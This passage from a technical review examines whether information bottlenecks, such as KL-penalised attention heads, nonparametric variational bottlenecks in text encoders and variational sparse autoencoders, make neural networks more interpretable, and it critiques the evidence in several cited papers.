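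The first few nats raised accuracy the most. Transmitting about one nat for every ten patches, or 20 nats for the whole image, raised it by one to two points, and increasing this to about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total KL, so each tenfold increase in information added about two points. If that rate continued, reaching 77% would take 100 nats per patch or more.

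With beta at zero, there was no penalty for transmitting information, but accuracy was still about one point below that of the unmodified model. Murphy attributes this gap to a small remaining effect of the bottleneck modules themselves.

The patches' votes also changed with beta, coming closer to agreement as the attention heads transmitted more information. Murphy measures the votes' diversity with the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σp², where p is the share of patches that favour a given class. If half of the patches favour "dog", a quarter "wolf" and a quarter "rug", the index is 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) ≈ 2.7 classes. Without attention, the index often exceeded 50 classes for a single image.

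The number of active heads changed most of all:

| Beta | Active heads, out of 36 | What the analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | The head responds to repetition, and so does a head in each of two other seeds |
| 4 | 4 | One head responds to repetition and another does not |
| 1 | 14 | One head partly matches the repetition head |
| 0.01 | 36 | Most patches receive updates that differ from the prior |

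Murphy counts a head as active if its KL exceeds 0.01 nats for even one patch in the validation set. At a beta of 10, the other 35 heads stayed below this low threshold on every patch, so they had almost completely collapsed.

### One head, step by step

At a beta of 10, the surviving head is in the last layer. Before that, the model processes the patches almost independently. The head compares the patches and sends each one a message. Only the last feed-forward part can use these messages before the classifier averages the patches, which makes communication between patches unusually easy to trace.

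Active heads in the heavily penalised models often used only one or two latent coordinates. This head used essentially one, so its message to each patch was simply a positive or negative number plus noise. Most patches received nearly the same "null" message. For 99% of patches, the KL was below 0.5 nats, which by the formula for a Gaussian latent puts the mean between −1 and 1, within one standard deviation of the prior's centre.

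Murphy began by inspecting examples to find out what the other messages meant. The paper shows two random samples from the 0.1% of patches with the highest KL, one with positive means and one with negative means, along with the head's attention maps. Many of the negative examples appeared to belong to repeated patterns, which suggested that the head marks a patch when similar patches occur elsewhere.

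In a second experiment to test the idea, Murphy took 1,024 random images and copied a random patch in each to 4, 16 or 64 other places. As the number of copies grew, the latent's mean for the original patch shifted further in the negative direction. The shift was consistent across a wide variety of starting patches, and the attention maps highlighted the copies. One head in the beta-4 model responded the same way, while another showed no systematic shift.

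This is stronger evidence than a set of extreme examples because the patches were chosen at random, the experimenter caused the repetition, and more repetition produced a larger effect. One head didn't respond, which also shows that pasting doesn't disturb every latent.

Even so, 64 copies cover about a third of the image and add artificial edges, and either the hidden content or the edges could affect the head. Pasting 64 different patches would have tested this, but Murphy reports no such control. Repetition is still the most likely explanation because the head attends to the copies.

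The description also covers only examples where the latent's mean is negative. The paper shows examples with positive means but doesn't explain what they have in common. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, one dimension often held two unrelated features in opposite directions, so the name "repetition latent" may describe only half of what this latent represents.

### Agreement across three seeds

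All three models trained at a beta of 10 had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition. To compare heads more precisely, Murphy measured how much information their messages share about which patch received them:

shared information = I(X; U) + I(X; V) − I(X; U, V)

Here X is the identity of the patch, and U and V are the two heads' messages. If each message carries 0.5 nats about the patch and the two together carry 0.6, they share 0.4 nats. Because the messages are noisy, even two samples from the same head don't agree perfectly, so the score divides the shared information by a typical value of the information each head shares with a second sample of itself. A score of zero means that the two heads share no information about the patch, and a score of one means that they treat the whole dataset identically.

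The heads from the three seeds had high similarity scores with one another. They also matched one head in the beta-4 model and one in the beta-1 model, though less closely. Murphy found few strong similarities between the four active heads at a beta of 4 and the 14 at a beta of 1.

Three seeds are a small sample, but the agreement is encouraging, given how much the seed affected the image autoencoders that Locatello and colleagues trained. Murphy suggests that, of the useful information patches could exchange, repetition may take among the fewest bits to send. If so, a strong enough penalty on transmitted information would leave little else in the messages, and different runs would tend to learn to send the same thing.

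The score measures agreement about content, and rotating a latent or reversing its sign does not change the score. It can therefore compare heads with many active coordinates, but a high score would not show that any single coordinate has a meaning.

### Simplicity through collapse

The penalty caused the small number of channels. All the bottlenecked models had the same architecture, and the number of active heads fell from 36 to one as beta rose. At a beta of 0.01, every head still had a probabilistic latent, but the paper does not describe what any of them signals. Making the latents probabilistic was evidently not enough to make them easy to interpret.

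Collapse helped by leaving a single head to study and reducing that head's latent to essentially one coordinate. Because a single coordinate leaves nothing to rotate, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the axes of a latent with, say, 20 active coordinates would be meaningful.

A method without noise might have produced the same simplicity. Researchers have long pruned attention heads to make Transformers more efficient, as Murphy notes. One could prune a ViT-Tiny to a single head and force that head's update through one deterministic number. If that head also signalled repetition, the benefit would come from having few channels and coordinates, regardless of how the rest were removed. Murphy doesn't include this comparison.

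Adding noise does make it possible to measure, in nats, how much information each message carries, whereas pruning only shows how many heads survive. Murphy can use this measure to map how much information the model transmits at each image patch and to compare models by how much they communicate.

Restricting communication lowers accuracy considerably. At about one nat per patch, accuracy was still only about 72% to 73%, so more than half of the benefit of attention came from communication beyond that level. The heads also became harder to interpret individually well before the models approached normal accuracy. Murphy attributes this to the heads taking on more varied functions as the penalty fell, and acknowledges a "wide gap" between the sparse models and those close to an unrestricted one.

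Murphy concludes more broadly that restricting information in training yields models that are "intrinsically more interpretable". The results support this for the most restricted model but give it little support for the more accurate ones. The spectrum of models may still be useful for research because it shows which kinds of communication appear first. Using it this way takes a lot of computation, since every point on it requires a separately trained model.

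### No edits and no matched baseline

Murphy also describes the models as "more amenable to control". The experiments show control over how much information flows, since the amount changes smoothly with beta. But no experiment in the main text or the appendices tests controlling a trained model by editing its latents. Every intervention changes the image and records the effect on the latent.

One could easily set the surviving latent to −2 for a patch that isn't repeated and see whether the model treats it as part of a pattern. If it does, the predicted class should change in a sensible direction, perhaps towards objects with regular textures, while other predictions stay much the same. There is some reason to expect an effect, because the training penalty discourages messages that don't help with classification, but we can't infer from the penalty what the effect would be.

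*Transformers as Communication Systems* extends the analysis to self-supervised learning, in which models train without class labels. Its abstract closely follows that of Murphy's paper and repeats the claim about control, but doesn't mention any edit.

Another attention bottleneck shows that such a test is practical. *TAB* (2024) describes a one-head layer for models that take both images and text. The layer uses no KL penalty. It caps the total attention over all patches at one and lets it fall to zero, which blocks all visual information. The researchers trained models with this layer to describe the differences between two images. When users edited the attention by hand, the descriptions often changed as expected. On three datasets, the models' captions were about as good as those of ordinary models.

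Murphy's evidence also lacks a measure of how interpretable the heads of an unmodified ViT-Tiny are. The paper reports only that model's accuracy and the diversity of its patches' votes. The pasting test could provide this measure by recording how far an ordinary head's output moves as the number of copies grows. If several ordinary heads responded as clearly as the surviving head, the bottleneck would have made a common function easier to find. If none did, the penalty would have created a simpler function than ordinary training produces.

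### Bottlenecks added after training

An older method, introduced in *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), also uses noise to study information in a network, but it doesn't change the trained weights. It was introduced for attribution, which means scoring how much each part of an input matters to a particular prediction. It shows where the relevant information is, but not what any latent coordinate means.

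The method replaces part of a layer's activation with noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

R is the original activation, and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R across the dataset. When λ is 1, the whole signal gets through, and when λ is 0, only noise does. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and, for each image, adjusts a separate λ for every position and channel to minimise the classification loss plus beta times a KL penalty.

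For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, the KL penalty at λ = 0.5 is ½(0.25 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1) ≈ 0.44 nats. At λ = 0.993, where the search begins, it is about 5 nats. The search lowers λ wherever noise does little harm to the prediction, and the remaining KL forms a heat map of the image. In one example, the area around some monkeys' faces had up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree had almost none.

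Schulz and colleagues tested the maps on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there were in a box around the object, then measured the share that fell inside the box. The share was 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 59.3% for VGG-16, compared with 46.8% and 44.1% for the best competing methods. The box isn't a perfect standard, since a classifier may recognise a train by the tracks outside it.

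Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to BERT, a language model, fine-tuned for classification. They removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for LIME, two widely used alternatives. On news articles, integrated gradients produced a slightly larger drop, 0.036 against 0.029. The results also depended on beta and on which layer received the noise. When beta was very small, the scores were hardly more useful than the raw activations.

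Two newer methods are designed to remove these dependencies. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding noise at different layers can give different explanations of the same prediction. For one image, the map from one layer highlighted a barrel, while maps from two later layers highlighted the tops and bottoms of the wheels. No single layer was consistently best. The paper's method gives each patch one λ and uses it in many layers at once.

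They evaluated the maps by adding pixels in order of importance, which should raise the class probability quickly, and by deleting them in the same order, which should lower it quickly. On ViT-Tiny, the architecture Murphy used, the insertion score was 54.2, up from 49.2 with the single-layer method, and the deletion score (lower is better) was 7.0, down from 8.0.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object to adding noise because random sampling can make the explanation differ from one run to the next. The choice of beta can also change the explanation substantially. A KL penalty is never negative, so it can't show that part of an input counts against a prediction. Their alternative scales the activations smoothly down to zero without noise and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

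The experiment applied the new method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The main measure was how much confidence fell when only the features with high scores remained, so lower values are better. On ImageNet, the new method scored 0.90 for images and 0.42 for text, compared with 1.16 and 2.60 for an earlier method that used noise. On Flickr8k images, the two methods scored almost the same, at 1.45 and 1.47. The methods differ in other ways besides the use of noise, but the results show that useful attribution maps don't require it.

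### Noise absent from training

Murphy objects to adding bottlenecks after training because the network never learned to work with them. Matching the mean and variance of each activation doesn't solve this, because the noise is independent across activations. If two activations are always equal in real images, independent noise will produce unequal pairs that never occurred in training. The network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes perturbation methods in general because the altered baseline lies outside the training distribution.

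The method formally guarantees only that the network can make its prediction without information from regions with a KL of zero. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still use that information when there is no noise. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, either dog may be enough for the class "dog", so the map could leave one out even though the original network relies on both.

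Murphy's models avoid this problem because the noise is present in both training and testing, so an attention update with a KL of zero carries no information. The drawback is that any explanation applies to the retrained model, not the one people wanted to understand. Zhu and colleagues make this criticism of LICO, another method that retrains the network.

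## Experiment: text encoders that drop vectors

Murphy's KL penalty simplified an image model by leaving almost all of its attention heads inactive. A related method for text removes whole vectors from the set available to attention. A small encoder trained this way, without word labels, grouped characters into units that largely match English words. However, researchers haven't labelled or edited single coordinates of the vectors behind these groups. Work on larger models has mostly measured accuracy and privacy instead.

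### Attention as a guess from noisy evidence

A Transformer represents a text with one vector per token, so the representation grows with the text. Giving each vector its own Gaussian noise and KL penalty limits how much information each one carries, but leaves the number of vectors unchanged. *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (Henderson and Fehr, 2022) introduces a bottleneck that limits both the number of vectors and the information in each. It is "nonparametric" because no fixed number of parameters can describe a latent that may contain any number of vectors.

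Their mathematics begins by rewriting ordinary attention as a statistical guess. Suppose that a hidden "true" vector is one of the vectors z₁, z₂, … that attention reads, and that the query u is a noisy observation of it. The probability of each candidate is proportional to its prior weight times how well it explains the query:

exp(‖zᵢ‖² / 2√d) × exp(−‖u − zᵢ‖² / 2√d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the keys. If we multiply out the second exponent, the ‖zᵢ‖² terms cancel, leaving exp(u·zᵢ/√d), the usual attention weight before normalisation, times a factor that is the same for every candidate. The output of attention is then the expected value of the true vector.

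For example, if d = 1, the candidates are at 0 and 2, and the query is 1, then the query is equally far from both candidates and only the prior weights matter. These are 1 and e² ≈ 7.4, so the candidate at 2 gets 88% of the attention and the output is about 1.76. Ordinary attention gives the same result from the dot products 0 and 2.

The computation is still the same, but the set of vectors is now a probability distribution, a mixture with one weighted point per vector. The bottleneck can make that mixture random.

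### Dirichlet processes and pseudo-counts

A Dirichlet process generates such mixtures at random. It draws vectors from a base distribution and gives them random weights that add up to 1, usually a few large ones and a long tail of tiny ones. The number of vectors has no fixed limit and their order doesn't matter, which is also true of the vectors that attention takes as input. The concentration parameter, which acts like a count of past observations, controls how random the mixture is. The higher it is, the more closely each mixture resembles the base distribution.

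The encoder supplies these observations by computing a pseudo-count and a Gaussian component for each token. The pseudo-count measures how much evidence the token provides and need not be a whole number. The Gaussian component is similar to the variational latents in other designs. An extra component, a standard normal with a count of 1, represents whatever the input leaves unknown. The counts add up to the concentration, and each component's share of the total is its average weight in the mixture.

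Suppose three tokens have counts of 3, 1 and 0. The extra component adds 1, which brings the total to 5, so the tokens' average weights are 60%, 20% and 0%, and the extra component gets the other 20%. During training, the first token's weight varies randomly around 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the counts were 30, 10 and 0, its average weight would be 73% and the standard deviation only about 7 points.

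A count of zero removes a vector. The layer adds the logarithm of each weight to the attention score, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no query attends to that vector. This still happens after training, when the model uses averages instead of sampling. The limit on the number of vectors therefore still applies at test time, but the limit on how much information they carry, measured in nats, does not.

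### Two penalties and a budget

The training loss adds two KL terms to the prediction loss, each with its own weight. The Gaussian term applies the usual penalty for a variational latent to each vector, weighted by the vector's share of the counts. The Dirichlet term compares the total count with a target of 1 + nΔ, where n is the number of tokens and Δ is a hyperparameter. A target above 1 lets the encoder supply some evidence without a penalty, much as free bits do. Henderson and Fehr found that this helped prevent posterior collapse.

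The Dirichlet term favours zeros only indirectly. It depends only on the total, but a limited total makes it worthwhile to concentrate the counts on fewer characters. With 40 characters and Δ = 0.25, the target total is 11. If every character has a count of 0.25, the standard deviation of each weight is nearly twice its average, so the weights are mostly noise. If ten characters have a count of 1 and the rest have zero, the standard deviation for those ten is about 0.9 times the average, so the encoder can send ten vectors more reliably than 40.

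Fehr (2025), in *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, a doctoral thesis, reports tests with the bottleneck between an encoder and a decoder. The models had to reproduce sentences from Wikipedia. These results are for models of about 76 million parameters, where a BLEU score of 100 means a perfect copy:

| Latent between encoder and decoder | Vectors kept | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Every vector, with Gaussian noise | 100% | 99.56 |
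| Vectors chosen by position | 20% | 99.52 |
| Nonparametric bottleneck | 15% | 99.51 |
| One pooled vector | 5% | 97.42 |

In a smaller model without the KL penalties, the same bottleneck kept every vector, so the penalties caused the model to drop vectors. The share of vectors kept closely followed Δ. Researchers can therefore set roughly how many vectors are kept, while the model learns which ones to keep and adjusts the number to each sentence.

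Choosing vectors by position worked almost as well for copying. A Transformer can evidently pack a sentence into whichever fifth of its vectors a fixed rule keeps. Good reconstruction from a few vectors therefore doesn't show that those vectors correspond to meaningful units.

### A character encoder with six layers

*Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (Behjati, Fehr and Henderson, 2023) was the first paper to use this bottleneck in stacked self-attention layers. Its encoder reads English Wikipedia text one character at a time and has six layers, with the bottleneck only in the last three. The decoder has two layers, so it can't make up for a poor encoding. The model is trained to restore the original text after 10% of the characters are deleted at random.

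In each regularised layer, a character's new pseudo-count is its previous count multiplied by a factor that the layer computes from the character's vector. A character with a low count in one layer therefore tends to have a low count in the next. The factor is an exponential and never reaches zero, so at test time the model treats counts below 0.1 as zero. The penalties grow stronger with depth. If the last layer drops a vector, the decoder can't read it either. (The Dirichlet penalty in the paper's appendix cancels to zero as printed, apparently because of a slip in the notation. The version in Fehr's thesis does not.)

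The lower layers kept about 99% of the vectors and the last layer about 35%. If a typical word has five letters and a space, 35% is about two vectors per word. In the lower layers, characters attended mainly to their neighbours. In higher layers, runs of characters attended to the same surviving vector, and these runs often looked like words or parts of words.

Behjati and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Characters in the same word predict one another better than characters in different words do, so merging them loses the least information.

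The size of the groups also depends on the penalty. As Behjati and colleagues increased it, the model merged characters into fewer vectors, until one vector represented the whole sentence. Beyond that, the latents collapsed to the prior. Regularising all six layers was too strong. Regularising only the last layer often produced a single vector for the whole sentence, and the validation loss was lower but not comparable. For the final model, they used the highest weights in their search for both penalties. The groups are therefore word-sized partly because of these choices, though they don't determine where the boundaries fall.

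### Matching groups to words

To measure the resemblance, Behjati and colleagues found the position that each character attended to most in the last layer. Consecutive characters with the same target formed a segment. They then paired segments with words, one to one, to maximise the overlap. F1 combines precision, the share of a segment that overlaps its word, with recall, the share of the word that the segment covers. If the segment "go" is paired with the word "good", precision is 100% and recall is 50%.

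| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 95.51% | 56.51% | 64.52% |
| With the bottleneck | 85.23% | 79.02% | 78.86% |

The standard model mostly formed segments of one or two characters, which rarely crossed a word boundary but covered only part of longer words. The bottleneck produced longer segments that covered much more of each word but sometimes ran past its end. The 14-point gain in F1 therefore came entirely from recall, while precision fell by 10 points.

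Longer segments could raise recall even if their boundaries were arbitrary, and the paper doesn't report a baseline with fixed-length segments. Cutting the paper's example sentence ("Whatever you are, be a good one.") into five-character chunks gives an F1 of at most about 50%. One sentence is a weak test, but it suggests that the model's boundaries are much better than arbitrary ones.

Spaces in the text also make the task easier, since a rule that split the text at every space would find nearly all the words. The result shows that a penalty on the number of vectors led the model to organise its attention around units that people already recognise, but not that the model can discover words in unbroken text.

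### Probes and unequal training

Behjati and colleagues also trained classifiers on the frozen encoders to find out what information the vectors held. One task was to assign short scientific texts to one of 20 sub-areas of a subject. The F1 score rose from 42.33% to 44.47% for computer science, from 44.02% to 47.13% for mathematics and from 48.83% to 52.32% for physics, and the average rose from 45.06% to 47.97%. The paper gives one figure for each model and no spread over random seeds, so it is hard to judge how reliable a gain of about three points is.

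Longer training could also explain any difference between the two models. Behjati and colleagues matched them on validation loss, at 0.19, so that both were equally good at restoring text. To do this, they trained the standard model for 2,500 steps and the bottleneck model for 8,000.

Their results for individual layers help to judge how much this matters. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers for four grammatical properties:

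| Property | Layer 1, standard | Layer 1, bottleneck model | Layer 6, standard | Layer 6, bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 73.06% | 83.44% | 83.84% | 85.31% |
| Singular or plural object | 64.98% | 76.46% | 77.56% | 82.07% |
| Main parts of the sentence | 28.80% | 33.23% | 42.12% | 57.66% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.06% | 50.07% | 54.65% | 60.75% |

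Layer 1 has no bottleneck in either model, yet the gains for tense and for singular or plural objects are larger there than in layer 6. Longer training is the obvious explanation, though the penalties on the upper layers could also have changed what the lower layers learned. For sentence structure and word order, most of the gain appears in layer 6, so the bottleneck is a more likely cause, but comparing against a standard model trained for 8,000 steps would be a better test.

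### Recognisable groups, unexamined coordinates

These experiments support the claim that the units of the representation become more interpretable. A person can see in the last layer's attention map which characters the model groups together. These groups are often words, which are easier to interpret than segments of one or two characters.

The experiments don't show what the individual coordinates of a group's vector represent, and each vector still has 512 of them. Behjati and colleagues didn't label coordinates, change their values or look for inputs that activate a particular one. The classifiers don't show this either, since each one can combine all the coordinates.

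It would be easy to replace the whole vectors for one word with those for another and check whether the decoder changes only that word. The nearest existing experiment is in Fehr's thesis, which mixed the latents of two sentences and decoded the result. With the nonparametric bottleneck, 88% to 89% of the mixtures produced a sentence different from both originals, even when one sentence had three times the weight of the other. With Gaussian noise on every vector, only 4% of these uneven mixtures did. This shows that the nonparametric bottleneck's latent space is smooth, but nobody specified in advance which sentence a mixture should produce.

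It is also unclear how much the noise contributed to the word-like groups, because Behjati and colleagues didn't compare their model with a noise-free one that drops vectors through a learned gate.

Information can also reach the decoder without passing through the noise, because the encoder's residual connections let a character's vector bypass the noisy attention step. The decoder then reads the surviving vectors without further noise.

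The study used small models (12 to 17 million parameters), one small collection of articles and one language. Each layer had a single attention head, partly to make interpretation simpler. With twelve heads, the same method could give twelve different ways to divide a sentence. Behjati and colleagues expect larger models and languages with more complex word forms to benefit more, but they didn't test this.

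### Larger pretrained models

Later work has applied the bottleneck to larger models, but without repeating the word test, labelling features or editing them. It has mainly measured performance on unfamiliar data and, more recently, privacy.

Fehr and Henderson (2024), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, converted pretrained Transformers to the nonparametric form without retraining them. Each Gaussian component has an original vector as its mean and a variance close to zero. The pseudo-counts reproduce the prior weights in the rewritten attention formula, and the extra component gets almost no weight, so the converted model gives the same output as the original. Fehr and Henderson could then add regularisation gradually by raising the variances or giving the extra component more weight. They set that component's mean and variance from the model's activations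 on its training data.

The largest gains were in summarisation. Fehr's thesis reports results for BART, a model of about 406 million parameters trained to summarise BBC articles. Its Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with human summaries, rose from 18.33 to 21.94 on chat conversations but fell slightly on BBC articles, from 36.42 to 36.25. Translation models improved on five of six unfamiliar datasets, but by only 0.14 to 0.51 BLEU points. Fehr and Henderson chose the settings using validation data from each new domain, an advantage the original models didn't have.

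They conclude that pretrained Transformers already represent information much as their theory describes, in that some differences between vectors are reliable and others are not. The gains are consistent with this conclusion, but other kinds of regularisation can also help on unfamiliar data.

The thesis does inspect attention maps for one news text. With the best settings, attention moved from tokens such as punctuation to the extra component, which suggests that the bottleneck was discarding tokens that mattered little. However, the maps show only selected layers, averaged over the heads, and the thesis doesn't measure how often the pattern occurs.

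The thesis also extends the bottleneck to fine-tuning models for speech, text, graphs and images, to make them rely less on misleading patterns in their training data. The evaluations of these models measure task performance.

### Noise that stays on

El Zein and Henderson (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, used the method to protect private information in text. They placed one bottleneck layer on top of BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Unlike Behjati and colleagues, they kept the noise on at test time and removed the residual connection around the attention step, so that information couldn't bypass the noisy latent. These two changes would also help with interpreting the latent, because everything later layers receive would come through it.

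El Zein and Henderson measured how easily an observer could tell the noisy embeddings of two texts apart. In judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the nonparametric version was 83.0% accurate, with a largest divergence of 0.34 between any two inputs. A version with separate Gaussian noise on each vector was 81.1% accurate, with a largest divergence of 1.20. By these measures, controlling the whole set of vectors worked better than treating each one separately. But they didn't examine what the remaining information means.

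The divergences also look too small to be totals. El Zein and Henderson report 91.7% accuracy and a largest divergence of 0.19 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. If a classifier is right 91.7% of the time on both kinds of review, the embeddings of the two kinds must differ by at least about 2 nats. Either the reported figure is an average of some kind, or the classifier receives information that the calculation leaves out. The ranking of the methods may still be correct, but we can't use these figures as a limit on how much a person would have to interpret.

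## Experiment: noise in sparse autoencoders

Behjati and colleagues had no noise-free version of their text encoder, so they couldn't tell how much the noise contributed. Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison because researchers can add noise to an already sparse dictionary without changing the rest of the design. Baker and Li found that a variational sparse autoencoder reconstructed a language model's activations slightly less well than an ordinary one and had many more dead features, which never become active. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a hybrid that learns how noisy each latent should be on each input and uses that noise level to switch the latent on or off.

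### Why noise might improve a dictionary

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder normally has one activation for a given input. In a forum post, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed drawing that activation from a Gaussian distribution, which spreads it over a region. They expected features to move apart, reducing their overlap, and similar features to become better organised. Baker and Li adopted this hypothesis in their paper and hoped the dictionary of features would become easier to interpret.

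The mathematics of a linear decoder gives little support to the idea that noise pushes features apart. Lu and colleagues show that independent noise adds an expected squared error of

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖wⱼ‖²

where wⱼ is the decoder's vector for latent j. This depends on the lengths of the vectors but not on the angles between them. Two vectors of length 1 with a noise variance of 1 add an error of 2 whether they are perpendicular or nearly parallel. Noise therefore puts no direct pressure on features to move apart, at least while the set of active features stays the same.

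### A fixed variance and a squared penalty

The variational sparse autoencoder in these experiments works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a mean μ for each feature in the dictionary.
2. The model adds noise with a fixed variance of 1, giving z = μ + ε.
3. A rule called TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
4. A linear decoder reconstructs the original activation from the values that remain.

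Training minimises the reconstruction error plus beta times the KL penalty. The usual formula for this penalty has terms for the mean and the variance. Because every σ is 1, the variance terms cancel, which leaves

KL = ½ Σⱼ μⱼ²

or half the squared length of the vector of means. Means of 3, 2 and 0, for example, cost 6.5 nats. Any other fixed σ only adds a constant, which has no effect on training. Without sampling, the model is thus an ordinary TopK autoencoder with an extra penalty on large activations, and nothing about it is probabilistic.

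This penalty squares each feature's mean, so it favours spreading activity over many features rather than sparse codes. It is 8 nats for one feature with a mean of 4, but 4 nats for two features with means of 2, and 2 nats for four features with means of 1. The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations, is 4 in all three cases. This difference may be why the KL penalty alone failed to produce sparse codes in the first experiments, and why the researchers added TopK.

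A coordinate drawn from a standard normal is almost never zero, though Baker and Li describe the distribution as a "sparse prior". Only about 8% of draws are within 0.1 of zero.

### Dead features and weaker reconstruction

Baker and colleagues first tested a single-layer language model. The variational version reconstructed activations less well and had many more dead features. When they inspected individual features, they judged the variational ones slightly less interpretable. The variational version also didn't make active features less similar to each other. With k = 64, their average cosine similarity was 0.0058 in the variational version and 0.0001 in the ordinary one, and with k = 512 the two values were nearly the same.

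Baker and Li also compared the two designs on the small language model Pythia-70M, using a dictionary of 2,048 features for the residual stream at layer 0 and k values of 64, 128, 256 and 512. The language model's predictions were consistently worse when variational reconstructions replaced its activations than when ordinary ones did. The variational autoencoder also explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, except at k = 256, where the two were equal. It did better on two benchmark scores for how cleanly a concept can be removed. Baker and Li inspected the features and found no large difference in interpretability. One feature from the ordinary dictionary seemed to respond to expressions of thanks, and one from the variational dictionary to emotions. These were selected examples, without a blind rating or an automated score for the dictionary as a whole.

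The paper concluded that variational methods were "not a promising direction" for sparse autoencoders and attributed the dead features to the KL penalty. TopK passes only the selected features to the decoder, so the other features receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. The KL penalty still applies to them and pushes their means towards zero.

Some of the evidence in the paper is hard to interpret. Its conclusion reports 82% fewer living features, based on 1,227 entries in one histogram and 6,970 in another. But the dictionary has only 2,048 features, so 6,970 of them can't be living. The paper is also inconsistent about cosine similarity, which measures how closely the reconstructions point in the same direction as the original activations. It reports that the variational reconstructions were slightly better on this measure, but its conclusion lists it among those that got worse.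 Similarly, the paper says two-dimensional maps of the features confirm that noise disperses them, then rejects that hypothesis in the conclusion. The maps were made with t-SNE, which doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups of points, so they are weak evidence for either view.

The two autoencoders differed in more than the noise and the KL penalty. The ordinary one, according to its equations, applied a ReLU before TopK and had a penalty on the sum of activations, and the variational one had neither. Only the variational one subtracted the decoder's bias from the input first. The KL penalty also increased gradually during training. Any of these differences could affect how many features survive. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between random seeds.

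### Noise and penalty together

Baker and Li attribute the dead features to the KL penalty because they regard the sampling step as only a way to make training possible. Writing the sample as a mean plus noise lets gradient descent work, but the noise is still a change from an ordinary autoencoder. They report no version with only the noise or only the penalty. The penalty is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't separate its effects from those of the noise.

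The small difference in variance explained also suggests that the noise may have been off during the measurement. Noise with σ = 1 in every latent would probably make reconstruction much worse, unless the means were far larger than the noise. If the evaluation used only the means, the results don't show how well the dictionary works with noise.

An autoencoder could reduce the effect of the noise by making its means larger. If it multiplied every mean by 10 and divided the decoder's vectors by 10, the output would stay the same except that the noise in it would be a tenth as large. The KL penalty discourages this because the penalty would become 100 times larger. Many sparse autoencoders also rule it out by fixing the lengths of the decoder's vectors. They do so because training could otherwise reduce an ordinary sparsity penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors, without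 changing the output.

### Noise and hard selection

The noise may also interfere with the TopK step, a possibility Baker and Li don't examine. When the noise is larger than the gap between the weakest feature TopK keeps and the strongest one it drops, it can determine which of the two is kept.

A made-up dictionary with four features and k = 2 shows the effect. The noise values below are typical for a σ of 0.2, much less than the σ of 1 in the paper:

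| Feature | Mean | Noise, pass 1 | Value, pass 1 | Noise, pass 2 | Value, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | +0.12 | **0.42** |
| B | 0.28 | +0.15 | **0.43** | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.27 | +0.20 | **0.47** | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 | +0.25 | **0.50** |

Without noise, the autoencoder keeps A and B. On the first noisy pass it keeps B and C, and on the second it keeps A and D, so these two passes over the same token share no features. The gap between B and C is 0.01, while the difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of about 0.28. C therefore exceeds B on about 49% of passes.

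In a large dictionary, the gap is usually tiny. If 2,048 means followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the 256th and 257th largest would typically differ by about 0.002.

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, a small amount of noise in a coordinate causes a small change in the output. With TopK, the same noise causes a much larger change, because one feature disappears completely and another takes its place. The decoder can't learn a consistent pattern for a given token when the features it receives keep changing.

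The effect in a real dictionary would depend on how many features have means far above the noise. Suppose that 100 of 2,048 features do, the rest have means near zero, and k is 256. TopK keeps the 100 strong features on every pass, but it always selects 256, so noise determines the other 156. Two passes over the same token would share only about 12 of those 156. With σ = 1, the features selected because of noise would have an average value of about 1.9, and the decoder would process them in the same way as the strong features.

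Such a dictionary would be difficult to interpret. People inspect a feature by looking at the tokens on which it is active, but a feature selected by noise on one pass would have only about an 8% chance of being active on the next. Using only the means would make the selection stable, but the decoder was trained on noisy selections, so it may not work well with stable ones. Baker and Li found recognisable features in the variational dictionary, so the selection can't have been random for every feature, at least during the inspection. Counting the features shared by two passes over the same token would show how serious the problem is.

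Murphy's attention heads kept their noise at test time and still transmitted usable messages. Unlike this autoencoder, the heads have no hard selection step and learn how much noise to use, so a head can reduce the noise when a message is useful enough to justify it.

### Learned thresholds

A learned threshold for each feature would avoid part of this problem. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, so noise in any feature can change whether another is kept. With a threshold, a feature is kept if its own activation exceeds a fixed value, regardless of noise in the other features.

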